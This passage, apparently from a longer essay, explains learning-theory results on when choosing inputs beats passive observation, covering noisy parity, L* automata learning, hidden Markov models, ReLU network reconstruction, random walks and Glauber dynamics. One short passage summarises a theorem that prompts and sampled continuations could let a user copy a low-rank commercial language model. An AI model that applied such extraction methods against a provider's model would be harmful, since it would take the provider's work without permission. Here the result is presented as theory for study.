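Parity with noise shows what a learner can gain by choosing its own inputs. Suppose the strings have 200 bits and noise flips each label with 10 per cent probability.

A thousand random examples are more than enough to determine the hidden set of positions. The true set matches about 900 of the labels, and the chance that any other set matches even 800 is less than one in 10²⁰. But there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) possible sets, far too many to score one by one.

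### Noisy parity from random examples

In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method that is only slightly faster than exponential. For strings of *n* bits, the number of steps grows like 2 to the power of *n*/log *n*. Servedio still lists this method as the fastest known when the noise rate is constant.

The method adds examples together. When a learner adds two strings bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, the correct label of the new string is the sum of the two correct labels. For 200 bits, the learner might cut every string into five blocks of 40. It finds examples that agree on the last block and adds them in pairs, which leaves only zeros in that block. After it clears three more blocks the same way, every remaining string is zero outside the first 40 positions. If the learner started with enough examples, there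 is a good chance that one of these strings has a 1 only in the first position. The label of that string shows whether the first position belongs to the hidden set.

Adding examples also adds their noise. The final label is a sum of 16 original labels, and by a formula that Blum and colleagues prove, it is correct with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8¹⁶, or about 51.4 per cent. To be confident about a single bit, the learner has to repeat the procedure tens of thousands of times and take a majority vote. Each repetition uses about 5.5 trillion examples, so the learner needs more than 10¹⁷ in total.

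For a problem of this size, guessing is faster. A learner can pick 200 examples with independent equations, assume that all their labels are correct, solve the equations, and check the result against the other examples. All 200 labels are correct about once in 1.4 billion attempts. An attempt takes well under a millisecond, so an ordinary computer could find the hidden set in a few days. But the expected number of attempts doubles with every six or seven extra bits, and for 2,000 bits instead of 200 it is about 3 × 10⁹¹.

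### Noisy parity with questions

A learner that can choose its inputs can ask for the label of the string with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. Blum and colleagues' method requires an enormous amount of work to build the same string from random ones.

One answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the noise is fresh on every repeat, the learner can ask 40 times and go with the majority. Hoeffding's bound gives the risk of error. In *m* independent trials, the chance that the observed share of wrong answers exceeds the true rate by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*mt*²). The majority can mislead the learner only if at least half of the answers are wrong, which is 0.4 above the true rate of 0.1. With 40 repeats, the bound is

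e^(−2 × 40 × 0.4²) = e^(−12.8) ≈ 0.0000028.

The chance of a mistake anywhere in the 200 positions is at most 200 times as large, or about 0.00055. So 8,000 questions are enough to find the whole hidden set with a failure probability below 0.001. For 2,000 bits, the same guarantee takes 46 repeats per position, or 92,000 questions in total.

Repeating a question doesn't help if the same error comes back each time, like a misprint in a book. About 20 of the 200 single-bit strings would then have wrong labels, and the learner couldn't tell which ones. It can instead pick a random string, flip the bit it wants to test, and ask for the labels of both strings. The correct labels differ exactly when the bit's position is in the hidden set. The comparison gives the right result when both labels are correct or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

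The errors on different random strings are independent, so the learner can again take a majority vote. With 60 pairs per position, the total failure probability is at most about 0.0009 by Hoeffding's bound. The learner can use the same 60 starting strings for every position, so it needs 60 + 60 × 200 = 12,060 questions. A learner with only random examples would need about 10²⁹ of them before it could expect to find two that differ in exactly one bit.

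None of these questions depends on an earlier answer, so the learner could list them all before it starts. Somebody else could also ask them and publish the answers, so the learner needs well-chosen inputs but doesn't have to choose them itself.

### Finding the bits that matter

Asking questions can help even when the data has no noise. Servedio gives the example of a rule on 1,000 bits that depends on only three of them: "(bit 1 and not bit 375) or (not bit 1 and bit 888)". When the examples are drawn at random from an arbitrary source, nobody knows a general way to find the relevant bits faster than trying every combination. Three relevant bits give about 166 million combinations, which is manageable, but 20 give about 3 × 10⁴¹.

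A learner that can ask questions starts with two strings that have different labels. It changes half of the positions where one string disagrees with the other, then asks for the new string's label. That label must differ from one of the original two, so the learner keeps the new string and that original and repeats the step. After about ten questions, it has two strings that differ in one position but have different labels, so the rule must depend on that position. Servedio reports that a method based on this search learns any rule with *k* relevant bits in time polynomial in *n* and 2ᵏ, which is only about a million for 20 relevant bits.

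Questions also make DNF formulas that never use "not" easier to learn. Take "(bit 1 and bit 2) or (bit 3 and bit 4)", and suppose the learner knows 1110 is positive. It turns off each 1 in turn and asks whether the result is still positive. Turning off bit 1 gives 0110, which is negative, so the learner turns it back on. The same happens with bit 2. Turning off bit 3 gives 1100, which is still positive, so bit 3 stays off. The learner has now found "bit 1 and bit 2", and it can find the other AND in the same way from a positive example in which bits 1 and 2 aren't both on. This method takes polynomial time, whereas learning such formulas from random examples is essentially as hard as learning DNF formulas in general.

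### Learning an automaton with a table

If real ciphers are secure, asking questions turns learning finite automata from a hard problem into an easy one. In work first presented in 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that learning automata from random examples is intractable if certain cryptographic problems, including breaking RSA, are intractable.

Kearns and Valiant's argument relies on examples of decryption, which anyone with the public key can produce by encrypting a message and labelling the result with the original. A learner that could use such examples to label new encrypted messages would have broken the cipher without help from the key's owner. They showed that an automaton of moderate size can do the decryption if each example includes some of the arithmetic already done and repeats its input many times. An efficient learner for automata would therefore break the cipher,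 even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. The result concerns the hardest automata, and typical ones can be learned from random walks.

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, a method that learns any automaton in polynomial time by asking two kinds of question. The learner can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, which is a membership query. It can also propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample, a string that one of the two automata accepts and the other rejects.

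L* keeps its results in a table, with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Each entry shows whether the automaton accepts the beginning followed by the ending. If two beginnings have different rows, they must lead to different states.

Suppose an automaton accepts a string of 0s and 1s when the number of 1s is divisible by three. The learner starts with the empty string as its only beginning and only ending. The automaton accepts the empty string, because zero is divisible by three. The learner then tries 0, which the automaton accepts, and 1, which it rejects. The string 1 must lead to a second state, so the learner adds it as a beginning and tries 10 and 11. The automaton rejects both, so the learner can't yet distinguish them from 1. It proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without 1s.

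Suppose the counterexample is 111, which the real automaton accepts. The learner adds 11 and 111 as beginnings. The rows for 1 and 11 look the same, since the automaton rejects both strings. But with another 1 on the end they become 11, which it rejects, and 111, which it accepts. So 1 and 11 lead to different states, and the learner adds "1" as a second ending to record the difference. The table now looks like this:

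| Beginning | Accepted as it is? | Accepted with 1 added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | A |
| 1 | no | no | B |
| 11 | no | yes | C |
| 111 | yes | no | A |
| 0 | yes | no | A |
| 10 | no | no | B |
| 110 | no | yes | C |
| 1110 | yes | no | A |
| 1111 | no | no | B |

The table has three different rows, so the learner proposes three states. It reads the transitions from the table. For example, 11 leads to C and 111 leads to A, so reading a 1 in state C leads to A. A 0 never changes the state. The proposal is correct, and the learner needed one counterexample and the labels of only 14 strings.

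The learner discovers at least one new state from every wrong proposal, so it makes at most 999 wrong proposals for an automaton with 1,000 states. Servedio explains that the running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

A learner that only has to be approximately right doesn't need a teacher who knows the automaton. It can test a proposal on random labelled examples and use any mismatch as the counterexample. If 460 random examples all agree with the proposal, the learner can be 99 per cent confident that the proposal is wrong on at most 1 per cent of strings from the same source. With membership queries as well as random examples, a learner can therefore efficiently do a task that no learner can do efficiently with random examples alone, if the cryptographic assumptions are true.

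### A robot that cannot start again

L* assumes that the automaton returns to its starting state before each question. A robot exploring a building usually can't do this, because each action begins wherever the previous one left it. In work first presented in 1989, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed that a robot can still learn the structure of such an environment in polynomial time by using a homing sequence.

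A homing sequence is a fixed series of actions for which the robot's observations along the way determine where it ends up, even if it doesn't know where it started.

Suppose that three identical rooms form a ring, and only room 0 has a lit lamp. The robot has one button that moves it to the next room and another that does nothing. This is the same automaton as before, with a lit lamp in place of acceptance. When the robot sees no light, it could be in room 1 or room 2. If it presses the move button once, however, the observations before and after the move settle where it now is:

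- Light, then dark: it is in room 1.
- Dark, then dark: it is in room 2.
- Dark, then light: it is in room 0.

One press of the move button is therefore a homing sequence. Whenever the robot sees "dark, then light", it can tell that it has arrived in the same room as the last time it saw that, even though it doesn't know the room's number.

The robot can use the homing sequence in place of a restart. It keeps a separate L* table for each series of observations the sequence can produce. To ask a question, it first carries out the sequence and notes what it sees. If it sees "dark, then light", for example, it goes to the table for that series, performs the next test the table needs, and records whether the lamp is lit. The robot gradually fills in the tables this way, without ever having to return to a particular room on purpose, until one of them yields a complete model.

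The robot also has to discover the homing sequence. At first it can act as if a single glance at the lamp were enough. Eventually it will see darkness, press the move button and find light, even though the same press in darkness once led to more darkness. This shows that one glance doesn't determine the robot's position, so the robot adds the press to its sequence and starts its tables again. It repeats earlier tests to catch such conflicts and extends the sequence whenever it finds one. Each extension separates positions that the robot had been confusing, so an environment with *n* states requires at most *n* − 1 extensions.

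The robot still needs a teacher to supply counterexamples. If its model is wrong, the teacher has to give it a series of actions, starting from its current position, that leads to something the model doesn't predict. Suppose a door opens only after 30 correct presses in a row on a two-button keypad. There are about a billion possible sequences, and until the robot enters the right one, its data contains no evidence that the door can open, so more computation on that data wouldn't help.

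Rivest and Schapire showed that the robot doesn't need the teacher in permutation environments, where no action takes two different states to the same state, because random exploration is enough. The ring of rooms is a permutation environment, but the keypad isn't, because a wrong press sends the robot back to the start from many different points. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other, since otherwise one irreversible step could prevent it from seeing the rest of the environment.

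These results depend more on acting than the parity example does. The robot chooses each action based on what it has just seen, so nobody could list its actions in advance without already knowing the environment. An observer with a full record of the run could fill in the same tables, but only because the robot had chosen the right tests.

### Choosing how a sequence begins

A hidden Markov model is random throughout, unlike the environments so far, which followed fixed rules with at most some noise in the answers. Its hidden state changes at random from one step to the next, and at each step it produces a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. Researchers use such models for genetic sequences, language and financial data. Learning one means finding a distribution over whole sequences that is close to the true one.

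Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, ask whether interaction makes hidden Markov models easier to learn. Learning them from complete random sequences is hard if parity with noise is hard, because an efficient learner for all hidden Markov models would also solve parity with noise. A hidden Markov model with only about 800 states can generate noisy parity examples, each with 200 random bits followed by the noisy label. Its hidden state tracks the current bit, the position in the string, and the parity so far of the bits in the hidden set.

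Kakade and colleagues let the learner choose how a sequence begins and then receive a random continuation. For noisy parity, the learner can ask the same question as before by choosing a beginning with a single 1 among the 200 bits. The continuation is the label with fresh noise. An observer would have to wait for the same beginning to come up by chance, which happens once in about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences.

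To handle other hidden Markov models, they generalise L*. The table again has beginnings for rows and endings for columns, but each entry is now the probability of the ending given the beginning. The learner can leave out a row that doesn't exactly match another, as long as it can calculate that row from the others. For example, if the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.2 after one beginning, 0.8 after another and 0.5 after a third, and all the other entries in the third row also lie halfway between those in the first two, the learner only needs to store the first two rows. The smallest number of rows from which all the others can be calculated in this way is called the rank of the distribution. It is never larger than the number of hidden states, so a small number of rows can summarise an enormous table.

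Kakade and colleagues prove two theorems about this approach:

- If the learner can ask for exact probabilities, it can learn any hidden Markov model in polynomial time. (They prove this for sequences of 0s and 1s.)
- If the learner receives only random continuations, it can do so when the model has high "fidelity", a quantity they define to measure, roughly, how clearly the continuations of different beginnings stand apart in samples.

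Noisy parity has high fidelity, at least 0.32 at 10 per cent noise, however long the strings are. But some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, and Kakade and colleagues left open whether random continuations are enough to learn those.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that an algorithm can learn any low-rank distribution by making queries, with no condition on fidelity. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the number of symbols, the sequence length and the accuracy required.

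The main difficulty is that errors accumulate. The learner works through a sequence one symbol at a time, and each step multiplies its current estimate by numbers it knows only approximately. If each step increased the error by 10 per cent, the error would be about 190 million times as large after 200 steps. Liu and Moitra prevent this by replacing the estimate after each step with the closest one that meets certain constraints. They use a measure of distance under which the replacement cannot be further from the truth than the original estimate.

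Their title refers to the fact that users of a commercial language model can ask this kind of question. A user writes the beginning of a text as a prompt and receives a random continuation. The theorem shows that the user could copy the model in this way if its output had low rank. Liu and Moitra study low-rank models as a simplified setting, and they don't prove that real language models have low rank.

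The theorems also assume that the learner can pick any beginning, including one that the process would almost never produce. This is reasonable for a language model. Kakade and colleagues also mention that people can complete prompts written by a model, and that an expert can demonstrate a task from a starting point the learner selects. The assumption is much less reasonable for something like the weather, since nobody can make a month begin with a chosen series of wet and dry days.

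### Taking a neural network apart

The same approach works on small neural networks. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and subtracts a threshold. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The network then adds or subtracts the outputs of its neurons. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gave the first polynomial-time method for learning any such network by choosing inputs and observing the outputs.

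A network with two inputs and two neurons shows the idea:

F(x, y) = max(0, x + 2y − 1) + max(0, 3x − y − 6).

Suppose a learner keeps y at 0 and slowly increases x. The output stays at zero until x reaches 1, then rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 2, and then with a slope of 4. One neuron switches on at each change of slope. The slope increases by 1 at the first change and by 3 at the second, so the two neurons' weights on x are 1 and 3.

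The learner finds the weights on y by changing y slightly on either side of each bend. The slope in the y direction is 0 before the first bend, 2 between the bends and 1 after the second. The changes in slope at the two bends, 2 and −1, are the weights. Multiplying each neuron's weight on x by the position of its bend gives the thresholds, 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the learner now knows the whole network. From a random input for which both neurons are on, it would have learned only their sum, 4x + y − 7.

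Earlier researchers had used similar methods on trained networks or proved that the methods work under strong conditions on the weights. Chen and colleagues had to handle networks whose neurons nearly cancel out. For example, three neurons can combine to output zero everywhere except for a tiny bump. A learner that checks the slope at both ends of a line and in the middle will usually find zero each time, so it can't tell which half contains the bump. Chen and colleagues instead divide the line into many short intervals, compare the slopes at their midpoints, and use linear regression to combine the neurons they find. They also prove that this search misses neurons only if they belong to a group of very similar neurons, which a much smaller network can approximate.

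Their theorem assumes that the learner receives exact answers and that the weights and thresholds are not too large. The learner has to reproduce the network's outputs with a small average squared error on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the limits on weights and thresholds, and the accuracy required.

When Chen and colleagues published this result, the evidence that random examples were not enough came from proofs about restricted kinds of algorithm and about somewhat different settings. They wrote only that their result "suggests" a separation. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) gave stronger evidence by proving that no polynomial-time learner can do even slightly better than always predicting the average output when it learns from normally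 distributed random inputs and outputs with a small amount of random noise. The proof assumes that no quantum computer can efficiently estimate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, even roughly. The paper describes this assumption as widely believed, but it is unproven.

The outputs of the networks in their proof zigzag up and down along one hidden direction. With 100 inputs, the zigzag can go through 20 or more cycles per unit of distance. A random input can land anywhere on dozens of waves, so its output gives almost no information about the direction. A learner that can choose its inputs can start from one point and move a short way along each of the 100 axes in turn. The output changes fastest along the axes closest to the hidden direction, so the learner can work out the direction from these rates of change. A little noise, drawn fresh for each answer, wouldn't prevent this,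 because the learner could repeat each question and average the answers.

For one-hidden-layer networks in general, the two theorems don't quite show that queries alone make the difference, because they also make different assumptions about noise. Chen and colleagues prove that learning is easy with queries and exact answers, while Li and colleagues prove that it is hard with random examples and noisy answers. Li and colleagues leave open whether some delicate algorithm could learn from random examples with no noise or exponentially small noise. Such algorithms exist for some related problems.

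### One part at a time

In all of these proofs, a random example depends on many parts of the hidden structure, while a well-chosen input isolates one of them. A single 1 in a string of zeros tests one position of a parity rule, and a short movement along a line finds where one neuron switches on. Similarly, L* finds an ending that separates two states. Random data may contain all the same information, but the learner would have to use computation to separate the effects of the different parts. The method works only if the learner can get answers about such unusual inputs, and some classes of rules stay hard to learn even then.

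## Proofs that watching for longer can be enough

A learner can sometimes get the inputs that make a hidden rule easy to find just by waiting, because enough examples arrive or because the process it is watching varies in a helpful way. In such cases the fourth premise fails, since the agent can get the data that make the computation easy without acting.

### More examples in place of more computing

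A learner can sometimes replace computation with more examples of the kind it already has. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that for some classes of rules, a larger supply of random examples reduces the time needed from exponential to linear.

Their proof uses logic puzzles, but the idea also works with products of primes. Suppose each input is a product and a position number, and the hidden rule gives the label 0 to every product except 10,403. For 10,403, the label is the binary digit at the given position in its smaller factor, 101, which is 1100101 in binary. So the input "10,403, position 2" has label 1, and "10,403, position 3" has label 0.

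A learner with unlimited computing needs only one example with label 1, because that example shows which product is special. The learner can then factor the product and work out all the other labels. A learner with limited computing can wait until the examples have revealed every digit of the factor. If each example shows a random binary digit of a factor of 10,403, the learner will have seen all seven digits after about 18 examples on average. Blanc and colleagues use an error-correcting code to add redundant digits to the solution, so that a learner that has seen most of the digits can reconstruct the rest.

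A fast learner needs more than a few examples, because otherwise it could be used to solve the puzzle without any. Suppose it needed only 20. Someone who had only the product could guess the 20 labels, run the learner, and check its answer by division. There are about a million ways to fill in 20 labels, and one of them is correct, so about a million runs would factor the product. With 1,000 examples there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, which is too many to try.

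For inputs of roughly *n* bits, the theorem gives this trade-off:

| Random examples | Computing time | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number | Exponential time is enough | None |
| About log *n* | More than polynomial | Randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem in polynomial time |
| A small fixed fraction of *n* | Exponential | Randomised algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT |
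| A larger multiple of *n* | Proportional to *n* | None |

An efficient learner may therefore need about *n* examples where one with unlimited computing time needs only a constant number, and under stronger assumptions the gap can be as large as any chosen polynomial. The third row assumes a version of the exponential time hypothesis, so it loses its support if the disproofs that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 are correct. The second row would be unaffected, because it assumes only that no polynomial-time method exists.

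Blanc and colleagues designed these rules to produce the trade-off, and they leave open whether their techniques apply to more natural classes. The examples also reveal the solution one digit at a time, so whatever produces them must already have the solution. Valiant pointed out in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions imply that some rules remain infeasible to learn from any number of random examples that a learner could process.

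### Examples that change one bit at a time

The order in which examples arrive can help more than their number. Suppose each new string is the previous one with a single random bit flipped, a sequence computer scientists call a random walk. The observer cannot choose which bit flips, but it can compare the labels before and after each flip.

For a noiseless parity rule, the label changes exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the hidden set. An observer watching a walk on 200 bits therefore knows the whole set once every bit has flipped at least once, which takes about 1,180 steps on average.

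This also works when noise flips 10 per cent of the labels, so the order of the examples makes parity with noise tractable. The observer can split 48,000 successive examples into 24,000 pairs, each of which tests one random position. Each of the 200 positions gets 120 tests on average, and the chance that any gets fewer than 60 is less than one in ten million. Each test is right with probability 0.82, as when a learner asks for the labels of two strings that differ in one bit. Taking a majority vote at each position therefore finds the whole hidden set with a failure probability below 0.001. The observer needs about four times as many labels as the learner that asked 12,060 questions, but the computing is still trivial.

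DNF formulas are harder to learn this way, because flipping a relevant bit often leaves the label unchanged. In "(bit 1 and bit 2) or (bit 3 and not bit 4)", bit 1 has no effect when bit 2 is off. Bshouty, Mossel and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Learning DNF from Random Walks* (2005) that an observer can learn DNF formulas from a random walk in time polynomial in the number of bits *n*, the number of ANDs and the accuracy required, which they measure on uniformly random strings. The fastest method they cite for learning from independent, uniformly random strings takes time that grows like *n* to the power log *n*.

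They build on a method that Jeffrey Jackson published in 1997 for learners that can ask questions. A DNF formula with few ANDs always agrees with some parity rule noticeably more or less than half the time. For instance, the formula above agrees with bit 1 on 11 of the 16 possible strings. Jackson's method finds such a parity rule, gives more weight to the strings where it is wrong, finds another, and repeats this until it can combine many of them into an accurate prediction.

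The hard part is finding the parity rules. With 1,000 bits, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ sets of up to ten positions. In Bshouty and colleagues' method, the learner starts with small groups of positions and adds one position at a time. For each group, it uses pairs of strings from the walk, perhaps a few hundred steps apart, to estimate whether any useful parity rule contains that group. If none does, the learner can ignore every larger group that includes it, which leaves only a polynomial number of groups to check.

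The method works with noisy labels as long as fewer than half are wrong on average, and a variant works even if the observer sees the walk only at intervals. But it needs more data than asking questions would. For a formula with a fixed number of ANDs, the number of examples has to grow at least in proportion to the number of bits, while the number of questions only has to grow with a power of the logarithm of the number of bits.

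Bshouty and colleagues also proved that, if one-way functions exist, a random walk can't always replace questions. Their counterexample is a rule whose labels look random to anyone without a secret key of *n* bits. The rule's labels on *n* special strings, in which one bit differs from all the others, reveal the key. A learner that can ask questions can get the key by asking about those strings. But when the key has 200 bits, only 200 of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings are special, so a learner that only observes a random walk of any practical length will almost certainly never see one.

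### Watching a robot press buttons at random

The robot in the ring of three rooms used its buttons to work out where it was. Suppose it instead presses them at random, and an observer sees which button it presses and whether the lamp in the current room is lit. The observer can still learn to tell the two dark rooms apart, because the presses that distinguish them come up by chance.

Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) proved in *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* that this kind of observation is enough for most automata, even if an adversary chooses how the rooms connect, as long as a coin toss decides whether each room's lamp is on. The observer has to predict the next lamp each time the robot presses a button. Learning automata by watching is hard in the worst case if certain ciphers are secure. The result shows that complicated connections alone don't account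 for that difficulty, at least for random walks.

Their method identifies each room by its signature, a table of the lamps the robot would see after every short series of presses. When the lamps are random, a short series is almost always enough to distinguish two rooms that differ in behaviour. For 1,000 rooms, a series of about 53 presses is enough with 99 per cent probability. Whenever the robot returns to a room the observer recognises, the observer can fill in a little more of the signatures of the rooms that follow.

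In one version of the method, the observer may answer "don't know", and the robot then goes back to its starting room. The observer never makes a wrong prediction, and the expected number of "don't know" answers is polynomial. But this observer isn't entirely passive, because its answer affects where the robot goes next.

Freund and colleagues removed the restart in a second version, so the observer has no influence. This version uses a weaker kind of homing sequence, which reveals where the robot has ended up only if the lamps show one particular pattern during the sequence. Such sequences are usually short enough to come up by chance. For example, a given series of ten random button presses comes up about once in 1,024 attempts. The observer doesn't know which sequences work, so it tries them all and drops those that lead to wrong predictions.

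The bounds are polynomial but very large. Even with restarts, the bound on "don't know" answers grows at least as fast as the fifth power of the number of rooms, which makes it far too large to be practical for a building with 1,000 rooms. A related algorithm for a simpler kind of automaton was practical enough for handwriting recognition.

Random pressing also doesn't make rare events common. At one press a second, a robot that knew the code could open the door with the 30-press keypad in half a minute, but a robot pressing at random would take about 68 years on average. The observer might predict everything it saw in the meantime and still know nothing about what was behind the door.

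### Watching a network change

A Markov random field is a network of variables that influence one another. Suppose 1,000 people each answer "yes" or "no" to a question, and each is influenced by a few of the others. An observer wants to find out who influences whom.

Comparing people two at a time may not reveal that their answers are related. Suppose Ann tends to answer "yes" when Bob and Carol agree with each other and "no" when they disagree. In a large collection of independent snapshots, Ann agrees with Bob half the time and with Carol half the time, as if their answers were unrelated to hers. The observer sees the pattern only by looking at all three together. With larger groups, checking every combination soon becomes infeasible, since 1,000 people can form about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ groups of six.

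Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel (2024), in *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier*, explain why this difficulty is probably unavoidable with independent snapshots. If influences can involve groups of up to *k* people, the running time of known methods grows roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. A much faster method would also solve a version of parity with noise in which the hidden set is small. Relatively few snapshots determine the network, so the network is a locked fact.

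They proved that an observer can avoid the barrier by watching people's answers change. At each step, one random person reconsiders their answer, given everybody else's current answers. Physicists and economists use this process, called Glauber dynamics, to model how particles or people respond to their neighbours. If each person is influenced by a limited number of others, about *n* log *n* updates are enough to find the network, and the computation takes about *n*² log *n* steps. The size of the groups affects the constants but no longer the power of *n*.

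The observer benefits from seeing one answer change while the rest stay nearly the same. Suppose Ann follows her rule 90 per cent of the time. If she reconsiders twice while Bob and Carol keep their answers, her two answers differ 18 per cent of the time. If Bob changes his answer in between, hers differ 82 per cent of the time. The observer can therefore discover that Bob's answer affects Ann's without guessing that Carol is involved.

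The random walk gave the same advantage for parity. When the world changes one variable at a time, two successive observations form a comparison in which nearly everything else stays fixed. An experimenter would choose such comparisons deliberately, but an observer doesn't need to if they arise often enough on their own.

Gaitonde and colleagues had to handle much more complicated influences than Ann's, where changing one variable may have an effect only under some conditions. They also assume that the observer sees every update, even when somebody reconsiders and gives the same answer. That is a demanding assumption for a social network, because people rarely announce that they have reconsidered something and not changed their minds.

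Besides making the computation easier, watching the changes can provide information that snapshots lack. If some people are hidden from view, even a reasoner with unlimited computing power may be unable to work out from snapshots which of the visible people influence one another. The sequence of updates reveals these connections.

### Data from sources that compute quickly

Independent snapshots of some networks can also be infeasible to produce. Drawing even one with the right probabilities takes more than polynomial time, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. Nature is unlikely to produce such snapshots either, if natural processes are no better at hard computations than computers.

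The usual definition of PAC learning requires a learner to succeed with examples from any source, including sources that no efficient process could imitate. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) studied learners that have to succeed only when an efficient process produces the examples. They proved that some classes of rules require exponentially many examples under the usual definition but only polynomially many examples and polynomial time under the weaker one.

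The proof uses evasive sets, which are sets of strings that an efficient source can hardly ever produce. A possible example is the set of texts whose hash begins with 100 zeros. Anyone can check whether a text belongs to the set, but finding a member by trial and error takes about 10³⁰ attempts. A source could have some members built in, but it would produce almost no others. A program of a million bits has room for about a thousand strings of 1,000 bits each.

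Suppose a rule gives arbitrary labels to the strings in an evasive set and 0 to everything else. Learning all the labels in the set would take an enormous number of examples. But a learner that gets its examples from an efficient source can memorise the labels it sees and predict 0 for every other string. It will rarely be wrong, because the source keeps producing the same few members of the set.

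The first result concerns the number of examples, so it is mainly about facts that are missing from the data. The second concerns computation, and gives a class of rules that are easy to compute but take more than polynomial time to learn under the usual definition, and only polynomial time when the source of the examples is efficient. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that there are large evasive sets whose members are easy to recognise. Proving the second assumption would prove that P ≠ NP. *Samplability makes learning easier* supports this assumption with a proof that such sets exist if everyone has access to the same truly random function.

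These results give only limited support to the case for watching, because the learner does well without discovering the hard part of the rule. It can do so because the source hardly ever produces examples that test that part. An agent that chose its own questions would have much the same problem, since an efficient agent couldn't produce many members of an evasive set either. The source's computing power also matters. For some classes, a source a little more than *n* times larger can raise the number of examples needed from polynomial to exponential.

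### Predicting any efficient process

Solomonoff induction can learn to predict any process that a program could generate, but it requires infinite computing power. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved that an observer with limited computing power could do the same for every process that runs in a reasonable time. Their proof relies on an assumption that, if true, would break most modern cryptography.

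The assumption is that an efficient method exists for estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. The estimate must be at least the length of the shortest program that prints the string with no time limit, and at most slightly more than the length of the shortest program that meets the limit.

Under this assumption, an observer can watch any unknown process that runs in polynomial time and learn to predict it in polynomial time. The process may involve chance, so the observer predicts probabilities, which must be within a distance ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of the steps.

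The guarantee is stronger when the record is longer relative to the program that generated it. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. Solomonoff's method initially gives every program a weight that halves with each extra bit, so this one gets a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. However long the observer watches, the method's total log loss exceeds that of the best possible predictions by at most about 1,000 bits. Over a million observations, the average excess is at most about 0.001 bits, so the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones by less than two percentage points on average.

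Hirahara and Nanashima give two algorithms that achieve something similar with limited computing power. The first needs a number of observations proportional to the program length divided by ε²δ, which is about a million times a constant for a 1,000-bit program with ε and δ both at 0.1. When δ is fixed, this is only a constant factor more data than any observer would need, even one with unlimited computing power. The algorithm must be given the total length of the record, and its running time grows very quickly as δ shrinks. The second algorithm's running time stays polynomial for every δ, but it needs far more data, around 10¹⁴ observations in the same example, even if each is a single bit and we ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

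The main obstacle is that some strings are computationally deep, meaning that a short program can print them if it runs for a very long time, but no short program can print them quickly. A possible example is a table that lists the winner of every position in some large family of chess endgames. A short program could print the table after analysing all the positions, but a fast program might have to contain most of it.

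The running time of an earlier algorithm by the same researchers grew exponentially with the depth of the record. That is manageable at a depth of 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million, but impractical at 1,000. The new approach cuts the record into blocks and treats everything before the current block as known. A block that is deep on its own may be shallow given the earlier blocks.

Efficient processes also can't create much depth. If the program has 1,000 bits, the depth of its whole output is almost always limited to roughly that amount. Over 200 blocks, this is an average of five bits per block, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the running time. Ignoring that term, at most a quarter of the blocks can have a depth of 20 bits or more. The observer can predict the shallow blocks efficiently. As the record grows, the depth is divided among more blocks, so deep blocks make up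 a smaller share.

The assumption is strong, because it implies that one-way functions don't exist and that anybody with the right algorithm could factor most products of large random primes. The second premise would then fail for many of the best examples of locked facts. If one-way functions do exist, the conclusion is false, because an efficient process can use a secret key to generate bits that no efficient observer can predict, however many it sees. An agent that found the key could predict them, but so could an observer that saw somebody else reveal the key.

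Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any assumption, that for binary sequences and a fixed level of accuracy, an efficient observer can predict a sequence exactly when an efficient algorithm can compress it, block by block, to nearly its theoretical minimum size. They describe a single family of algorithms that predicts every sequence that any efficient algorithm can predict, though they say it may be too slow to use.

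Both results are about predicting the next observation, which is not always enough for an agent. An observer could learn to predict the two matching lamps as well as possible and still not know which one drives the other.

### How much a limited observer can learn

Whether an observer needs to act depends partly on how much it can learn from the data it has, and the usual measures of information don't capture this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure for observers with limited computing power. The paper divides the information in a dataset into structure that the observer can learn and perhaps reuse, and information that looks random to the observer, even if a more powerful one could predict it. It calls the amount of structure "epiplexity", short for "epistemic complexity".

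Epiplexity is the amount of information in the best model of the data that the observer has enough computing power to use. The best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict.

A simple way to estimate it is to train a neural network, plot its prediction error as it learns, and measure the area between the curve and its final level. If the error starts at an average of 4 bits per symbol, falls steadily to 1.5 bits over a million symbols and then stops falling, the area is ½ × 2.5 × 1,000,000, or 1.25 million bits. A list of random passwords would give almost no area, because the error would never fall. A single sentence repeated a million times would also give very little, because the network would learn it at once.

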